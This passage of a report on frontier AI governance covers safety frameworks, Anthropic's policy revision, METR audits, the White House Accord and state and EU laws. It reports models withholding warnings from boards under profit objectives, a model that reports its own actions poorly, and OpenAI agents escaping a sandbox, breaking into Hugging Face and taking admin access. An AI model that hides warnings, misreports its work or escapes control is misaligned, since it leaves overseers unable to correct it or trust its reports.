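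Profit may not be the specific cause either. In a further test on four models, So replaced the profit objective with other wordings. "Maximize growth" raised dismissals by 9.7 points, profit alone by 8.3, an instruction to pursue profit and safety together by 6.4, and one to use reasonable diligence by 6.1. The differences among these four are small enough to be chance. An instruction about safety alone had almost no effect. Many ordinary business objectives seem to make models more likely to dismiss a warning, and adding safety to a profit objective may not undo this. That would matter at a public benefit corporation, whose instructions to an AI assistant might well mention both.

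The experiment also can't show that the models made worse decisions. It used reports on which competent reviewers could disagree, so some of the warnings the models held back under the profit objective may not have deserved the board's time. When a danger was obvious, every model escalated it whatever its instructions. The experiment didn't compare the models with human managers, who have careers and shares to protect and may filter out much more.

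However, a single AI system could apply the same bias to every report in the company, whereas one manager's bias affects one department. A developer would probably use its own models to summarize reports, including evidence about those models. GPT-6.1 Astra had poor results on reporting its own actions, which would be a serious defect in a model doing that job. A board that received such summaries would probably satisfy the duty of oversight, because it would have a reporting system and wouldn't know what the system left out.

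Directors can check for this easily. If a company produced 1,000 borderline reports a year and its system behaved like the average in So's experiment, the board would not see 256 of them even without the profit objective, and the objective would keep back another 139. A committee that read 30 of the withheld reports at random would find about 11 of those 139. It could also run all the reports through a second system with no business objective and read the ones on which the two systems disagreed.

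## Published safety commitments and outside audits

Directors who receive a warning about a model must decide whether it is serious enough to delay a release. If a rival is about to launch, they will be tempted to accept even serious dangers. Developers try to limit that temptation by publishing frontier safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them. A framework helps only if the company follows it when doing so is expensive, and outsiders can't check that without access to the company.

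### How a framework works

A framework consists mostly of if-then rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A rule of this kind works in three steps:

1. Staff test the model, for example by checking whether novices do better at laboratory work with its help.
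2. If the model seems to have crossed the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards. Here they include classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and controls that make the model harder to steal.
3. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back until they are.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company should also state the largest risk it will accept and pair each capability threshold with a measurable standard for the safeguards. For example, a company might decide that once a model raises novices' success at a weapons task by ten percentage points, the company's classifiers must block 99.9% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. Outsiders could then tell whether the company had followed its rule.

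Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, more companies promised to publish such policies, and some legislatures have since made publication compulsory.

A company can change its safety framework much more easily than its certificate of incorporation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders will learn of a change but may have no time to object before then.

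### How much the companies promised

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores partly reflect how new the field is, since airlines have had decades to learn from accidents. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

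| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice on every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out what the risks are | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring them and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, even though governance needs no scientific breakthrough. A company can appoint a risk officer or have internal auditors check its safety work now, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

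Vague wording also weakened the frameworks. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and didn't make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors'. If every company accepts whatever risk its rivals accept, the whole industry can lower its standards without anybody breaking a rule.

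The study scored companies' documents, giving credit for including a commitment regardless of its quality. It did not assess conduct, so a company that ignored its own framework could outscore a more careful company.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to checking conduct by looking for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises they made to the Biden White House in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven may protect their weights well without publishing how, so a low score shows that outsiders can verify little, not that a company broke its promises.

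Anthropic (2026) lists lapses the company found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also changed the deadline it had missed, from every three months to every six, to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first used its stronger safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard covered.

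These are small changes, and Anthropic gave sensible reasons for some of them. But it is hard to know how much to rely on a rule that the company can rewrite when it finds the rule inconvenient.

### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's original policy contained the industry's best-known promise to stop if safety fell behind. In the passage PC Gamer quotes, the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic cannot keep up with the required safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need at each capability level to keep risk acceptable.

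Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that general promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has a significant lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
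- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" means, for now, that a model could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic was ahead in September 2026, but a lead of a few months over OpenAI might not have been enough to trigger the first promise.

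In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a risk report every three to six months. As before, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead and inform the board and the trust. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

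This gives the trustees a direct veto, which they lack over most decisions, and it applies to the excuse a racing company is most likely to use. But someone has to decide that the excuse played a major role, and the executives write the first account of their own reasons. In April, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer.

### The reasons and the criticism

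Anthropic (2026) says the old policy pushed staff to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and that other developers copied the approach. But Anthropic gives three reasons why it could not continue as before.

Anthropic's tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose 75 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and nine succeed, while six of another 75 succeed without it. The difference is four percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten, so the model may not help at all, or it may more than double a novice's chance of success. A larger trial would narrow the range, but by the time it ended the company would have a stronger model. Anthropic says that it took precautions in such cases, but that uncertain results did little to persuade governments or other companies to act.

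Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards that the policy's highest levels would require. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably take government help. Anthropic could have defined the highest levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

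Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is its most important argument, and Gan's race model only partly supports it. In the model, a company that held back alone hurt its own prospects but still made a catastrophe less likely. However, Gan's companies are all equally careful. Anthropic's argument works if its own models are much safer than its rivals', or if its research makes theirs safer too, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of either condition.

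According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, the old policy had always allowed for revision and included a warning that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards. But many readers, including people deciding whether to work there, had understood the promise as unconditional, and Anthropic had benefited from that impression.

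The change weakens the case that a company can bind itself by publishing safety plans more than it weakens the case for publishing them. A promise to pause matters only when keeping it requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected the sacrifice to become too great. It withdrew the promise openly, before reaching the levels that would have tested it.

### What a full audit would involve

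In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's safety practices and reports whether they meet a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a system of such audits for the leading developers. They argue that public information isn't enough because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by examining private accounts and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

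Under one proposal, auditors would examine the whole company instead of testing one model at a time. A model can do harm before any customer uses it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Auditors would therefore look at how staff use models internally, how well the company protects its secrets, and how it makes safety decisions.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

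- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 requires more access to private information and covers risks from the company as a whole. They recommend it as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
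- Levels 3 and 4 need methods that do not exist yet. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Auditors' access could include a model's internal workings, training records, interviews with staff, and figures on how the company uses its computing power. Those figures would help enforce an agreement on speed, because an auditor could see how much computing power went into capability research.

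To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contracts to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and they see an urgent need for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, like the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

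Some of the authors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business if companies adopted the plan. The plan's greater weakness is that it can't yet deliver what matters most, because a level 2 auditor still can't be sure that a company is telling the truth.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing to such an audit so far is a pilot study by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk of agents inside AI companies operating outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

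METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the part of the February report on AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

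On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

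This conclusion is much less comforting than "low" suggests, because models are becoming more capable every few months, and a risk that is low only because they are weak will rise as they improve.

Private access also let Jurkovic and colleagues see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But they had seen only the internal version of the report, so they couldn't check whether Anthropic had described its systems accurately. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

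METR took on that review before Anthropic gave METR's staff wider access. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and workspace. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

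The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic still had the right to remove confidential information, and this time it did so. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

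That is a reasonable motive, since a race would get worse if every audit revealed the leader's methods. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment, much as investors trust an auditor who has seen accounts they haven't.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues against relying on METR at all as a check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

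METR has repeatedly criticized the evidence in Anthropic's risk reports, so it doesn't appear to be telling Anthropic what it wants to hear. Its lack of authority is the more serious problem. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. The clearest known effect of METR's reviews has been on what Anthropic writes, and no public account describes a model that Anthropic delayed or withdrew because of what METR found.

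### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

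Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that signing was voluntary. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations but includes no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start".

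The deadlines came later. On 3 December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Until those standards are written, an auditor can describe what a company does but has little basis for failing it.

Each company will also hire its own auditor. Gan found that even a good audit would not slow the race by itself. It could still make companies more careful at a given speed. Other industries have tried several forms of private oversight, with very different results.

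### Chemical companies that policed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care, which had codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. For more than a decade, members did not have to let outsiders check whether they followed the codes.

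In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report by law. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry can't easily regulate itself without explicit penalties, because careless companies can join to share in the good reputation without changing what they do.

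Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in 2013 with data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They tried to account for possible differences between companies that join and those that don't, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

But in a separate study, the same researchers estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. Both estimates depend on how well the studies adjusted for which companies joined. If both are right, the difference may be due to who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while the neighbours breathe the pollution. Members seem to have used the programme to prevent accidents because those were expensive for them.

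AI developers have a similar reason to welcome help fixing models that delete customers' files, but they have less reason to act on advice about dangers to people who aren't their customers.

### Nuclear operators that depend on each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined.

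INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years. The team spends around two weeks there and gives the plant a grade. INPO doesn't make its reports public, but the industry's chief executives learn how their peers have done, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

In the early 1980s the typical nuclear plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2010 it usually had none, INPO's head told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The decline can't all be attributed to INPO, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after 1979 and there was no group of plants without INPO for comparison.

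The case of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, suggests how much INPO depended on the regulator. Joseph Rees describes it in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO criticized the plant's management privately for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

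The system has also failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the commission had caught it in time.

Rees's title explains why operators accepted such intrusive inspections. A second meltdown anywhere could have closed every plant in the country, so each operator needed the others to be careful. AI developers are in a similar position, because one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. But most American nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could share their best methods freely. Anthropic, by contrast, removed evidence from METR's assessment to keep it from rivals.

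### A trial that changed who paid the auditors

Unlike either industry, the Indian state of Gujarat offers a controlled test of how to organize an audit. The state required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories from 2009 to 2011. They left about half under the old rules. For the other half, they made four changes:

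- They assigned auditors at random, so that a factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit on particles in their smoke. When the researchers had engineers measure the same chimneys, the figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests the auditors had made them up.

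Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The factories had good reason to respond to an honest report, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show which had the largest effect. But the auditors worked in the same profession and the same cities under both sets of rules, so their honesty depended heavily on who chose, paid and checked them.

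The same researchers ran a second experiment that roughly doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited some factories. The inspectors found more violations but did not impose more of the costly penalties, and average pollution barely changed.

### When an audit changes what a company does

Auditors in Gujarat told the truth once lying stopped being profitable, and the same incentives apply to AI auditors. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report carries a 50% chance of losing the contract. An honest, harsh report would then cost the auditor $1 million on average. If another body rechecks one audit in five, and an auditor caught lying loses accreditation worth $10 million, a false report costs $2 million on average and the auditor is better off telling the truth. If the body rechecks only one audit in twenty, the average penalty for a false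 report falls to $500,000, and lying is more profitable.

METR avoids part of this problem because it has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access, which may matter as much to an evaluator as a fee. The auditors that companies hire under the Accord will depend on them for both payment and access, as did the auditors in Gujarat who invented readings. Six companies could easily arrange to pay auditors from a common fund and assign them at random, although few auditors have the expertise, and companies would worry about an auditor that had just audited a rival.

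Rechecking is harder for AI than for chimney smoke, because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number. Rechecks would work better for simpler facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, who can copy a model's weights, and whether the classifiers are switched on. A routine outside check might have found the gap in Anthropic's classifiers long before eleven months had passed.

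An honest report also has to have consequences for the company if the findings are bad. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, and INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom had little effect until the federal commission closed the plant. Responsible Care had no power to close plants, and its members' plants polluted more than similar plants outside the program. A frontier developer that fails an audit under the Accord may face questions from its board and its customers, but nobody outside the company gains the power to stop its next model.

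## Laws and regulators

A legislature can give someone outside a company the power to stop its next model. A statute can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement like the White House Accord, so a careful developer doesn't lose customers to a rival that skips the same precaution. Legislators can also make companies disclose what they would rather keep private, and can let a regulator act before anyone is hurt, whereas people can sue for damages only after an injury.

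### Why better boards may not be enough

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware and an expert on company boards, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that good governance inside companies can't replace regulation from outside. Companies with respectable boards sold tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol, and he expects some companies to use AI just as irresponsibly if the law lets them.

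Strine argues that shareholders can profit from a company that does harm, because companies pay out profits for years before the harm comes to light. He dismisses as nonsense the textbook theory that shareholders should want the company to avoid harm because they get paid only after it has met everyone else's claims. If a company pays its shareholders $40 billion and later causes $100 billion of damage, the victims can usually claim only against what is left in the company. AI staff who sell their shares before a disaster also keep their money.

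Strine also thinks competition wears down good intentions, much as clean soccer players start to foul when the referee lets everyone else do it. Outside directors often don't understand new technology and don't like to admit it. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the board apparently didn't realize that the company had used its own shares to insure itself against a fall in its share price.

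He still wants stronger boards, with a committee that specializes in the company's main risks, as OpenAI's safety committee does. He also blames large investors who threaten to replace managers unless profits rise. This argument is weaker for frontier developers because investors have no such power at OpenAI or Anthropic, although competition still affects both companies.

### Three laws for frontier developers

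California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law of its kind. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union's AI Act covers many uses of AI and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
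| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue. | Largely the same developers | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market. The strictest duties generally start at 10^25 operations. |
| What they must do | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days | Nearly the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Document the model and respect copyright. For the most capable models, also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. |
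| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026. Older models have until August 2027. |

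The most important rule in SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework legally binding. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers subjects such as dangerous capabilities, outside evaluators and the risks of using models inside the company (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

SB 53 doesn't set safety standards of its own, so each company decides what to promise in its framework. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic, which a California Assembly analysis lists as a supporter of the bill, dropped its general promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this. Having to keep its promises also gives a company a reason to make them vaguer.

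New York requires the same frameworks and reports on new models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It differs mainly in that its new office can write its own detailed rules, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls broad.

The European law goes further than either. Developers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks whether or not they have promised to, and the Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. American developers that want European customers have to comply too.

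### The break-in that California's law did not cover

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state concluded that the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this injures or kills someone;
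- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage to property;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone;
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The attack probably fell outside the law anyway, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

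A regulator that receives reports only of injuries lacks information about near misses that could help it prevent injuries. If SB 53 had covered the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, the state would have received a report on each within 15 days. Instead, it had to send subpoenas, and it complains that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

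Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, proposed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. New York's law will have a gap similar to SB 53's, since the definition IRMI reproduces also counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

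In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a case in which, according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems.

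The following month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### Enforcement and the size of the fines

There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without the extra safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models that are very good at hacking. OpenAI said it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording, which it had written itself, was ambiguous and was meant to cover only models that could also work alone for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, Fortune (2026) reported.

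The attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The lawsuit that followed in November uses laws that are older and more general than SB 53. Those laws let a judge order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaks its framework.

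That fine is small. If a developer would lose $200 million by testing a model for three more months, as its framework requires, a certain penalty of $1 million won't persuade it to wait. New York's maximum of $3 million, which comes from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, is hardly more of a deterrent. A European fine could be. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, so waiting would be cheaper if the chance of the full fine were above about 13%. (AlgeriaTech gives the European maximum as 7%, but that is for banned uses of AI.)

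The American laws may still influence companies in other ways. A false statement about safety could embarrass a developer or help injured people sue it.

### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps people like the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, who can't easily see the company's evidence.

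Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates. They must also share the reports every quarter with directors, except any director accused in them, so a warning can reach the board without passing through the chief executive.

The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of legal dangers. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees.

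The law also protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate. That excludes METR and researchers at other companies. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and Mikita Balesni was working with other developers. Even if OpenAI fired them for those conversations, this part of SB 53 would probably not protect them.

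### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, and some Republicans and AI companies want it to. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a clause that would have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years.

That December, President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

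A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the plan depends on courts or Congress. Neither had stopped California by autumn 2026, when the state was investigating OpenAI and Newsom was asking for more rules. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

The best argument for Congress overriding state laws is that fifty different laws would waste developers' time without making models safer. So far the states have avoided this, because New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. A federal law could also do things no state can, such as setting a pace for the whole country. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the United States would have no statute written for frontier AI.

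### Disclosure, standards, licences and pace

Laws on frontier AI can do four quite different jobs:

| Kind of rule | Example | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Publish test results and report incidents | Outsiders can't see how dangerous a model is. | A customer who knows may not care about harm to others. |
| Safety standard | Block 99.9% of a fixed set of weapons requests | Companies save money by exposing outsiders to danger. | Companies can meet the standard and still race. |
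| Licence | Get permission before training or releasing a model | Damages come too late, or are more than a company can pay. | The regulator may approve a dangerous model or refuse a useful one. |
| Limit on pace | Cap the computing power used for capability research | Each company speeds up because its rivals will. | Developers beyond the law's reach carry on. |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. The European law adds a general safety standard. None of the three requires developers to get a licence or limits how fast they develop AI.

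When nobody knows whether a model is safe, a company under a disclosure rule publishes the uncertain results and can release the model, while a licensing rule like the one for new medicines would require the company to get better evidence first. Anthropic faced this kind of uncertainty when its tests couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Limits on the pace of development address dangers that remain even when every company is careful. In Gan's race model, a common limit on speed reduced the chance of catastrophe far more than extra spending on safety did. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would have to see how developers use their computers, and none of these three laws requires that.

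### When a rule helps and when it only causes delay

Rules can also slow down useful work for no benefit. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a model in *To regulate or not* to distinguish when rules help from when they only slow work down. Two companies race for a large prize. A careless company works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability *p* of a setback in which it loses everything. Companies tend to copy whichever approach earns more.

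When the prize is close, it matters far more than the cost of precautions or the income from early products, so both can be ignored in the calculation. Suppose the prize is worth 100 for each month of a race at the careful pace, and carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast. A careless winner gets the prize sooner, so the prize is worth 150 a month if there is no setback. Two equally fast companies split the prize.

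| Chance of a setback | Each of two careful companies earns | Each of two careless companies earns | A careless company earns against a careful one | Effect of a rule that makes both careful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Each loses 10 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Each gains 20 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | None, since both are careful anyway |

In the middle row, both companies earn more if both are careful than if both are careless. But a company that doesn't know what its rival will do earns 45 on average by being careless (60 if the rival is careful, 30 if it isn't) and only 25 by being careful (50 or nothing). Both companies therefore end up careless, and a rule requiring care would raise their earnings from 30 to 50 each.

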